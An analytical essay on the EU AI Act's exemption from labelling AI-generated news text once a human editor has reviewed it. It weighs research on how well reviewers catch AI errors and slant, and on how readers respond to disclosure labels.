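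Between 13 and 15 of the physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately, epocrates reports. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

A private reply to a patient does not fall under Article 50(4), but these physicians resemble the reviewers the European Commission has in mind. They knew the subject, exercised professional judgement in their work and could change anything in the text. The exact rate is uncertain because the study involved only 20 people and four errors, and the physicians might have been more careful with real patients. Even so, they would have to do much better for their review to be a reliable safeguard.

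The number of errors that reach readers depends on how many the draft contains as well as the share that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 news summaries a month and 5% of them contain a serious error. Editors who miss two-thirds of the errors publish about 33 of those 50 summaries uncorrected, while editors who miss a fifth publish ten. If the newspaper switches to a system that makes serious errors in only 1% of summaries, even the weaker editors publish about seven. The quality of the draft can therefore matter more than the quality of the review, but the exemption does not depend on draft quality. The actual improvement may be smaller than in this example, because people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them.

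Journalists have also missed problems in AI drafts. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) examined professionals who used AI to turn articles into short news videos. An editor found six major and eight minor errors in the videos. AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. When the editor asked whether "training my own railings", a phrase in one script, was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

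The study was very small, and many of the errors were empty dialogue, excessive length or awkward phrasing rather than false statements. But the editor, who had not worked on the script with the AI system, immediately noticed problems that the journalist had persuaded herself to accept. The law lets the person who prompted a text also review it, but a second reader may well review it better.

### Slant that survives approval

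A text can be accurate in every detail and still misrepresent a position. The first research on this used writing assistants that the experimenters had deliberately biased. In 2023, Naaman and colleagues found that such an assistant swayed the people who wrote with it and that most of them did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* confirmed the effect in two further experiments with 2,582 participants in all, whose stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

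Most newsrooms use ordinary AI systems that nobody has deliberately biased. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested three such systems, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In the study, 1,501 adults in the UK each wrote short opinion paragraphs on three political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph on each proposal based on the participant's rating, bullet points or full text. Participants had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

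They edited it only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were tiny. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own. Röttger and colleagues then showed both versions to 10,017 other people, without revealing who had written what, and left out the cases in which the writer had preferred their own paragraph. Readers formed different impressions of the same writer:

| Readers' impression | Change with AI (100-point scale) |
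|---|---|
| The text is informative | +23.4 |
| The writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| The writer is angry | −3.7 |
| The writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |

Some of these changes were improvements, and the writers were glad to seem clearer and better informed. Most did not want to seem more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that made them seem so. The distortion was about half as large when the AI model had the writer's full paragraph. A columnist who only asks a chatbot to improve her finished text may therefore still publish something more extreme than she meant.

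The person who holds an opinion is probably the reviewer best qualified to judge whether a paragraph reflects it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing. This slightly overstates what the experiment shows, because participants risked nothing by approving a paragraph and nobody asked them to check facts, which is the minimum the Commission expects. The finding does show a problem that fact-checking would miss, since an overconfident column can consist entirely of true statements.

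Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models short human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the voice and meaning of the original. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic in the main analysis except atheism, where it made them less favourable.

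No human reviewed the posts, but Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that people would refuse to share a post that contradicted their own position. They therefore counted only posts that stayed on the same side of the issue. The shifts they found are those that would remain after a reviewer rejected every post that switched sides.

They also modelled what happens if people keep reading each other's AI-edited posts. In the simplest version, the AI system turns an opinion *x* into:

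f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here *m* is how much of the original opinion the system preserves, and *ν* is the position towards which it pulls. People then update their opinions by combining their initial view, which has weight *λ*, with the edited views of others. If everyone uses the system, everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the average opinion eventually moves by:

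shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The one-off bias is the average change from a single round of editing. For example, if a population's average opinion is 0.45, slightly against a proposal, one round of editing by an AI system with *m* = 0.8 and *ν* = 0.8 adds 0.07. With *λ* = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.6, so the average settles at about 0.56, slightly in favour. In simulations on real social networks, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

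These results come from a model, and newspaper readers do not influence each other in the simple way its formula requires. The empirical part is more relevant to Article 50(4), because it gives some support to the earlier example of forty newspapers whose AI system consistently favours a rail operator. An editor who compares one edited text with its original may see nothing to correct. The slant is visible only when many texts are compared, but the exemption requires people to review them one at a time.

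Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. They ran 78 posts about abortion through it five times each and collected 1,170 claims. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more readily than posts in favour of abortion rights. The difference came mainly from one line in X's instructions to Grok, which was to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A publisher that reads only the articles could miss a cause like this, which an editor might spot quickly by reading the AI system's standing instructions.

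### Whether it helps to know that AI wrote the text

Reviewers seem to check a text more closely when they believe a machine wrote it. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) asked 60 master's students of translation in China to edit two Chinese translations of a 460-word English text about festivals. One was by a professional and the other by GPT-4, and an independent translator had judged them broadly comparable. Half the students saw the translations correctly labelled as human or machine work, and the other half saw the labels swapped.

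Students made 18% more changes to a translation labelled "AI" than to one labelled "human", averaging 7.48 changes instead of 6.35. With the "AI" label, 27% of students made at least ten changes, compared with 13% with the "human" label. They also rated the supposed AI translations lower, at 12.35 points out of 15 instead of 13.67.

More changes do not mean a better text. Cao and Zhou planted no errors, and students also marked down the professional's translation when they believed it came from a machine. Some of the extra work may have been needless, and people who alter correct sentences can introduce mistakes.

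Röttger and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the writing task with 669 new participants and showed some of them pop-up warnings about the effects of AI writing. One warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Participants had to acknowledge the warning they saw twice, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

The two findings are compatible. Cao and Zhou compared people who thought they were editing a machine's work with people who thought they were editing a colleague's. Röttger's participants all knew already that AI had written the paragraph, and a general warning added little. A newsroom should therefore tell its editors which drafts come from AI, even if it plans to publish them without a label, but it should not expect much from a banner reminding them to be careful.

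### What got into American newspapers

The experiments took place under artificial conditions, but published journalism also provides evidence. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, dated June to September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

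The researchers then checked 100 of the AI-generated articles and 100 human-written ones by hand. They found at least one made-up or false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. Typical examples were invented quotations, wrong statistics and events with the wrong date.

AI may not account for the whole difference. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones, and small newspapers usually have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes. Detectors can also be wrong about a particular article. But if 41% is roughly right, many publishers either didn't check these texts or checked them badly.

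Most of these newspapers have no reason to follow EU law. If they had published for EU readers after August 2026, the exemption would have applied differently to their failures.

**Invented quotations and wrong figures.** As with the council summary, an overlooked error does not by itself rule out the exemption. If an editor confirmed the figures in a report on a hospital budget but missed an invented remark by its director, the newspaper could argue that it had reviewed the text. Its case would be much weaker if the article contained several invented remarks, since one phone call to the hospital would have exposed them. Russell and colleagues could see only the published articles, so nobody can tell how many of the 41 would have qualified for the exemption.

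An outlet called Argonaut consisted entirely of AI-generated articles published under the names of invented reporters. The researchers could find no details about any of its staff. Invented reporters can't meet the exemption's conditions, so Argonaut would have needed to label its public-interest text unless a real person had reviewed the articles and someone had accepted editorial responsibility for them.

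**An AI-generated quotation in a human article.** Pangram classified a Calexico Chronicle article about a grant for greener school grounds as human-written, but one quotation in it looked AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the person quoted probably supplied it in that form. If so, the newspaper had not used an AI system to write anything, so it would hardly be the deployer of the quotation and would not need the exemption. Diligent fact-checking would not have revealed the AI use, because it would only have confirmed that the source provided the statement.

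In a separate sample of 200 newspapers with AI-flagged articles, 186 had no public policy on AI. Some may have had internal rules, but readers could not tell what kind of review to expect.

### The charge of "humanwashing"

Some critics think that such failures follow from relying on human oversight at all. Ben Green argued this in 2022 about algorithms that governments use to make decisions about people. He wrote that policies requiring an official to oversee the algorithm rest on an untested assumption that people can do this effectively. If they cannot, the policies do harm by letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the results, which helps to "legitimize" those algorithms.

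Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use with greenwashing, because it reassures people without telling them what the human does. The metaphor comes from machines such as remotely operated vehicles, which send information to a person and receive her commands. But keeping a colleague "in the loop" can also mean just keeping her informed. If a newspaper sends its editor a copy of each AI-written article as it goes online, she is in the loop only in this weaker sense, and she would have control only if the article waited for her decision.

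Wilson and colleagues also object to laws that remove a protection when a human is involved. Their example is the GDPR, whose focus on solely automated decisions gives companies an incentive to add a person to the process and say little about that person's role. Article 50(4) has the same structure, because a publisher that adds a reviewer no longer has to label the text. The review also costs the publisher less when the reviewer does less.

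The criticism fits the exemption less well in two respects. The agencies Green describes could use human oversight to escape accountability, but a publisher can rely on the exemption only if someone accepts legal responsibility for the text. The Commission also does not count cursory approval as review. However, these differences affect who is to blame for an error more than how likely anyone is to find it.

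Wilson and colleagues also argue from a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together improved results on tasks that involved creating something, but worsened them on tasks that involved making a decision and where the AI system alone was better than the people. Checking a draft is closer to deciding than to creating, so review may add less as AI systems improve.

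That conclusion would be too pessimistic for fact-checking. An editor needs information that the AI system did not have or did not use, such as the hospital director's answer on the phone, but she does not need greater knowledge overall. The critics are right that adding a human reviewer guarantees nothing, which is a reason to find out which reviews work.

### What makes a review work better

The most promising improvement is to make reviewers compare the draft with its sources. According to *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of language models on journalistic tasks, models may make confident claims that go beyond their sources, and citations help users check these claims. Citations help only if the reviewer opens the sources, and they make the problem worse if she is reassured by how many there are.

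To catch omissions as well, before looking at the draft an editor could read the source and note the three or four points the article must contain. This would also weaken the anchoring effect, because she would already have her own view of the story.

Software can take over part of the search for errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, because different systems missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

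These figures look much better than the physicians', although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and an editor who gets thirty baseless warnings per article will soon ignore them. The result still suggests a sensible division of labour in which several AI systems look for wrong statements, and the editor checks what they flag, reads the rest and concentrates on what is missing. Publishers cannot leave the whole job to the software, because the Commission does not accept automated review.

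Evidence for limiting the number of drafts is less direct. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had more to read for no benefit. A newsroom could avoid this by generating a draft only when an editor asks for one.

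Better drafts also leave more time for checking. Dartmouth reports that adapting an AI system to individual physicians' writing styles improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software. They base these proposals on research on human attention but do not test them.

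Publishers can test how well their editors review AI-generated text by planting errors in it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version for researchers. In one task, participants have 15 minutes to summarise an article with the help of a chatbot instructed to introduce specific mistakes. The score is the share of those mistakes left in the summary. A newsroom manager could insert a wrong date or a false attribution into some AI drafts and count how many the editors correct. The publishing software would have to block these drafts from going online, or the test could misinform readers.

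*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to evaluate AI summaries. The task included a planted check designed to be simple and easy to see, but only 24% of the workers passed it, despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing. Without the check, the other 76% might have been mistaken for careful reviewers. Crowdworkers are not editors, but any workplace that counts approvals could make the same mistake.

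A short test cannot rank individual editors. If an editor catches three of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 11% to 60%. If she catches 15 of 50, the range narrows to 19% to 44%, which is enough to show a problem, because even at 44% she would miss more than half of the errors.

Langer and colleagues contrast this kind of testing with checklists, which cover, for example, whether staff have received training or have a stop button. Checklists take few resources but do not show whether oversight works. Experiments do show this, but they take many more resources and their results apply only to the setting tested. The researchers suggest using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. A large publisher with hundreds of AI drafts a week could manage a few planted errors a month. A charity with two employees would gain more from having the second employee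 read what the first one approved.

Reviewers also need to be able to reject AI drafts. The health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The rate had been 12% before the hospital system refined its instructions to the AI model, so the staff apparently responded to quality. Some may have ignored the drafts out of habit, so low use does not prove careful review. But it shows that people do not automatically accept AI drafts when they can easily write their own replies.

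Röttger's participants were just as free to reject the AI text, but they preferred their own paragraph in only 16% of cases, so permission to reject a draft is not enough. It probably matters that the health professionals were answering their own patients and might have needed only a minute to write a reply themselves. An editor who rejects a 900-word article at 5 p.m. may have nobody free to fill the page by 6 p.m. Her newspaper can make it easier to reject the article by keeping a spare one ready or letting her run the story the next day.

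## Whether readers should be told about AI use in reviewed text

A careful editor can remove every error from an AI-written article, but an AI system still wrote it. Whether readers should be told this depends on what an AI label is for. It can warn them that a text may be unreliable, or tell them who or what produced it. Food packaging carries both kinds of label. A "use by" date warns of a risk, while "Product of Portugal" gives only the origin.

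### What the label is for

The exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers about possible errors. A reviewed text should contain fewer errors, and someone is responsible for any that remain, so there is less to warn about. The exemption makes little sense if the label is meant to tell readers whether AI wrote the text, because human review does not change that.

SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, a summary for technology lawyers, says the transparency duties should help people recognise AI-generated content and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. According to the Code, its labels indicate a text's origin, not its trustworthiness.

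The exemption works against the Code's description of the label. If publishers label only what Article 50(4) requires, labels will appear only on text that nobody has properly reviewed or for which nobody is responsible. A reader who knows the rule would be right to take the label as a warning, whatever the Code's drafters intended. That could discourage publishers from labelling more than they must, because a newspaper that puts the "AI" icon on a thoroughly checked article would be using the same mark as a website that posts AI drafts unread.

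In *AI-generated journalism*, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) found most of the text rule's possible aims unconvincing. A bare label does not tell readers whether a text is trustworthy. It does little against disinformation, because the rule applies to true and false text alike. It also gives readers nothing to enforce, since the Act lets them complain about a missing label but not object to AI-written news. The remaining aim is to respect a moral right to know that AI produced the text. They ask why, if that is the aim, the right should end when an editor takes control of the text.

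### What readers say they want

Piasecki and colleagues also surveyed Dutch readers, more than two years before the rule applied. A polling company showed 227 people a news headline about either a private donation to the national museum or rising immigration. The headline came with a label attributing the article to either a human journalist or an AI system. Participants rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

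Of the participants, 60.3% agreed with the statement that they would feel manipulated if nobody told them that the news they read was written by AI and not a human journalist, while 21.5% disagreed. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about six percentage points. Neither the topic nor the label on the headline made a significant difference.

Piasecki and colleagues conclude that the exemption is "contrary to the interests of the audience", because people would feel manipulated even if an editor had reviewed the text. The survey does not establish this, because its statement did not mention review and some participants may have imagined an article that no person had read. "Manipulated" is also a loaded word, and asking whether people would like to know might have produced a different figure.

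The participants were less interested in doing anything with the information. Only 29.9% wanted to know more about how the news was produced and distributed, while 45.4% did not. On being able to filter out news from the source, the average answer was 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the neutral midpoint of 4. The paper describes this as "moderately high agreement" because it treats 3 as the midpoint.

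Later surveys asked separately about AI-made news that a person oversees. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov polled about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Denmark and France. According to *What the public wants*, a summary on Journalism.co.uk, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 62% with news made entirely by people. For AI-made news overseen by a person, the figure was 21%, according to Reporterzy.info's *Journalism in the age of AI*.

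Human oversight closed only nine points of a 50-point gap. Many readers seem to care who wrote the news as well as whether someone checked it. Some may also doubt that the checking happens. MediaPost reports that only 33% of those polled thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who distrust it. A promise of human review may mostly reassure people who already trusted the publisher.

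Greater familiarity with AI has not obviously changed this. In the institute's 2026 survey of nine countries, 12% were again comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*), though 38% were using generative AI every week to get information, up from 24% a year earlier. Simon (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 24% had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week.

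Other research has examined more directly whether readers want a label, not only whether they are comfortable. According to the research review in *More Human or More AI?* (2026), readers consistently want disclosure when AI produces most of a news item and people provide some oversight. Much of the text the exemption covers fits that description.

### How labels affect trust

Labels can also mislead readers. Altay and Gilardi found in an experiment that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The researchers attributed this to readers assuming that AI had done everything without supervision. That assumption would be wrong for a reviewed article, so a bare "AI" label could mislead readers about the text even if it is accurate about the text's origin.

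The obvious remedy is to mention the review in the label. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 40 people in the Netherlands. They excluded six of them for overlooking a label. Everyone first read four articles without labels. One group then read articles with a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that listed what the AI tool had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

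| Measure | No label | One line | Detailed label mentioning review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Participants chose to see the article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Participants would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The single line did not reduce trust, but the detailed label significantly reduced trust in the article only for lifestyle topics. Willingness to subscribe fell significantly only with a detailed label attributing most of the article to AI, in which case 22% would have subscribed.

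The experiment cannot show that mentioning human review makes matters worse, because the detailed label was also longer and described much more AI use. Any of these differences could have put readers off. The unlabelled articles always came first, so boredom or growing suspicion may have contributed to the result. The researchers recruited participants around a research campus, and two-thirds of the 34 people analysed were aged 25 to 34. A better test would compare two labels that differ only in the words "reviewed by an editor".

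The interviews are more informative. Twelve participants gave AI use as a reason for not subscribing, and one explained that if AI makes most of the news, "then I can just get the news myself". This reader was concerned about paying for something a chatbot could provide, not about errors. It is sensible to use information about a text's origin in this way, and an editor's fact-check does not replace that information.

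Although the detailed label lowered some measures of trust, 22 of the 34 participants preferred it to the single line. They valued knowing what AI had done and where to report a mistake. If trust falls because readers have learnt something relevant, that alone does not justify withholding the information. The drop in trust is a problem if readers wrongly infer that nobody checked the article.

Showing readers an article's sources may help more than describing how it was produced. Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, though they still rated them as accurate and fair. The drop in trust was smaller when the label also listed the article's sources.

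### The case for the exemption

Publishers have long been responsible for text their editors did not write. If an editor rewrites an intern's draft, the newspaper does not normally tell readers, because it is responsible for the article either way. Someone wrongly accused of fraud in an article needs to know who published it, and an AI label would not help her.

The exemption also gives publishers a reason to review AI-written text. Suppose a check costs €10 in staff time. If labelling an article about a hospital closure would cost a newspaper €30 in lost readers and subscriptions, checking it is cheaper. If labelling a weather report would cost only €2, the newspaper will label it and publish it unread. Labels would then tend to appear where readers mind AI least, since studies find that people accept it more readily for weather and sports results than for investigative reporting.

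If every AI-written text needed the same label, publishers would lose this reward for reviewing it. Readers would be unable to tell a newspaper that checked its articles from one that did not, at least until the second published a correction.

Some people in the media also object to detailed state rules about what journalists tell their readers. AlgoSoc's *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024) reports that Agnes Stenbom, speaking from the industry's perspective at a 2024 panel, warned that such rules could come close to regulating journalism itself. The Scandinavian unions later made a similar objection to records of individual reviews. But Stenbom also thought media organisations should do more than their limited duties required, and should work out together how to be transparent.

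The best of these arguments is that the exemption gives publishers a reason to check AI-generated text, but that incentive depends on enforcement. If nobody finds out, a publisher can avoid the label by approving an article unread, without the work of a real check.

### The case against

An article without a label may be human-written, outside the rule or exempt, as MJRC points out, and readers cannot tell which. If it is exempt, they have to trust a review they cannot see, by a person they usually cannot identify. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss errors, and newsrooms may also find it harder to keep up these reviews as they use more AI. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on the experience of 20 media managers, describes human oversight as "increasingly under pressure".

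The exemption can also make the more responsible publisher look as if it uses less AI. Suppose two newspapers each publish 100 AI-written articles a month about local politics. One has an editor check every article and labels none, while the other publishes them unchecked and labels them all. A reader who prefers human reporters and relies on the labels will choose the first newspaper, though both use AI equally.

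The comparison with the intern's draft is also less helpful to publishers than it seems. Newspapers already tell readers where articles come from, even when nobody doubts their accuracy, by printing reporters' names, crediting news agencies and marking guest columns. Article 50(4) does not stop a newspaper from putting a reporter's name above an article that an AI system wrote and she only checked. Readers would reasonably assume from the byline that she wrote it.

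Critics have long feared that the exemption would cover almost all professional journalism. At the 2024 panel, the law professor Natali Helberger said the duty would most likely not apply to editorial media content. Piasecki and colleagues, including Helberger, asked whether a media organisation publishes anything without some degree of editorial control.

The Guidelines have since addressed part of this criticism by making clear that an AI-generated article needs a label if nobody has examined it, even in a famous newspaper. But the better a newsroom follows the Guidelines, the fewer labels its readers will see, so the stricter definition of review does not solve the problem for anyone who thinks readers should know a text's origin.

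Piasecki and colleagues proposed a narrower reading, under which the exemption would apply only if a journalist had transformed the AI's text so much that it no longer counted as AI-generated. Paraphrasing would not be enough. This reading would give readers the information they say they want, but it would make the exemption redundant, because the rule covers only AI-generated or manipulated text. The proposal is better understood as an argument for amending the Act.

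It is less clear that labels would protect readers from slanted text. Russell and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message often failed to make it less persuasive. If forty newspapers carried an AI system's one-sided account of a rail closure, labels would usefully let readers and rival journalists notice the common origin, but they might not stop the account from influencing readers.

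On balance, the exemption is a reasonable way to deal with unreliable text, but it poorly serves readers who want to know how their news is made. A different rule could serve both aims by requiring one label for AI-written text that a person has reviewed and another for text that nobody has. Publishers would still have a reason to review if readers preferred reviewed text, and the rise in comfort from 12% to 21% suggests that some would. The incentive would be weaker than it is now, when a publisher that reviews its text can avoid the label.

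### How often newspapers disclose AI use

Newspapers have rarely told readers about AI use when the law didn't require it. Russell and colleagues' detector flagged about 9% of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025. They checked 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. Allowing for chance, the true share of flagged articles with a disclosure is probably between 2% and 7%.

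The figure shows that readers learn little about AI use when publishers decide whether to disclose it. It does not measure how many of these articles would have needed a label under the EU rule, because an editor may have reviewed many of them.

AI use was also uneven, so readers could not simply assume a low rate everywhere:

| Articles flagged as partly or fully AI-generated | Share |
|---|---|
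| English-language news | 8.0% |
| News in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in three leading national newspapers | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three newspapers | 4.5% |

The three newspapers are The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The figure for other languages mostly reflects Spanish-language news. Machine translation may account for some of that figure, but a small test by Russell and colleagues suggests that it is not the main cause.

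Opinion pieces are the hardest case for the exemption. In the three national newspapers, the share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, and politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests used AI far more than regular columnists. People read a senator's column to learn what the senator thinks. An editor can check the column's facts without knowing whether its argument, emphasis and tone came from the senator or a chatbot, but the newspaper can still publish it without a label once an editor has reviewed it.

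Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors to state whether they used AI when they submit an article. EU publishers have a practical reason to do the same, because an editor who does not know AI wrote a column may not realise it needs a label or a review.

No comparable figures exist yet for Europe since August 2026. MJRC began its study with a few news organisations in Hungary, Romania and Germany, and two researchers assess each one independently. It planned to publish a first report in November 2026, but it appears not to have published any findings by early December.

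MJRC's study will record what each newsroom publishes about its AI use, including any labels in a sample of articles, and compare this with what the newsroom says in surveys and interviews. If a newsroom describes drafting most of its summaries with AI but never mentions this on its website, the comparison should reveal the difference. The study will not measure how much AI-written text lacks a label or judge whether any organisation complies with the law. MJRC uses no AI detectors because it considers them unreliable. The survey and interviews are voluntary, so the least careful newsrooms may not take part.

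### Options between silence and a full label

A publisher can tell readers about AI use even where the exemption applies. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, argues that the two usual formats both fail. A one-line label makes readers hunt for signs of AI that it mentions but does not explain, while a detailed one is easy to scroll past. The readers in the earlier experiment suggested several alternatives, which the table sets beside the usual formats:

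| Option | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site-wide statement | How the publisher generally uses and checks AI | It does not tell them about a particular article |
| One-line label | AI helped with this article | It leaves out what AI did and who checked it |
| Detailed label | What AI did and how people reviewed it | Many readers will skip it |
| Short label with details on request | The main fact, and more if they want it | Few may open the details |
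| Graphic showing AI's share | How much of the article AI wrote | It does not measure review |
| "No AI" label | People did all the work | Readers cannot check it |

The graphic is the least suitable for reviewed text. Marta, who checked every claim in the article on lead in school drinking water, would have to show that AI wrote 97% of it. Jonas, who rewrote the sentences without checking any claims, could show 60%. Readers would probably trust Jonas's article more, even though he hadn't checked it.

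A "no AI" label would reduce the uncertainty about unlabelled articles only if many publishers used it. Otherwise, a missing "no AI" label would be as ambiguous as a missing "AI" label is now.

The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper in the American study, publicly bans generative AI for producing content "in all circumstances" and says it can fire staff who break the rule. The New York Post, also in the study, prohibits it too. A ban is the clearest message a reader can get, but it doesn't show whether a particular article used AI. The study sampled only newspapers with at least one article flagged by a detector, so both newspapers had one. A flag does not prove that anyone broke the rules, but a reader who suspects a breach has no way to check.

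PennLive, a news site in Pennsylvania, is among the 12 publishers whose policies allow AI. One of these policies requires journalists to verify AI-generated material and tell the audience about the use of AI and its limitations. PennLive's owner, Advance Publications, discloses AI use in weather reports, where it is most common. The detector flagged 81% of the company's weather articles. Weather reports are a sensible place to start because one standard note can cover hundreds of similar articles, but readers don't learn from it whether AI was used in the company's other articles.

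The three-level guidelines that ARD, ZDF and VAUNET presented in December 2026 come closer to a graded system. They allow more disclosure than a choice between a label and no disclosure, though the general notice at the middle level has the same weakness as any site-wide statement.

The most promising label for a reviewed article is a short line that mentions both the AI system's work and the human check, with a link to the details. A newspaper could write, "AI drafted this article from the council's minutes. Ana Silva checked it." The line would distinguish the article from one that nobody had checked and give readers a person to ask. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, eight of the 11 people who preferred one-line labels suggested adding details on request, and the one-line labels did not lower trust.

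Nobody in that experiment saw this exact wording, so the evidence is too weak to justify making the wording compulsory. Publishers could test it cheaply by showing it to half their readers and comparing how many in each group keep reading, report errors or cancel their subscriptions.
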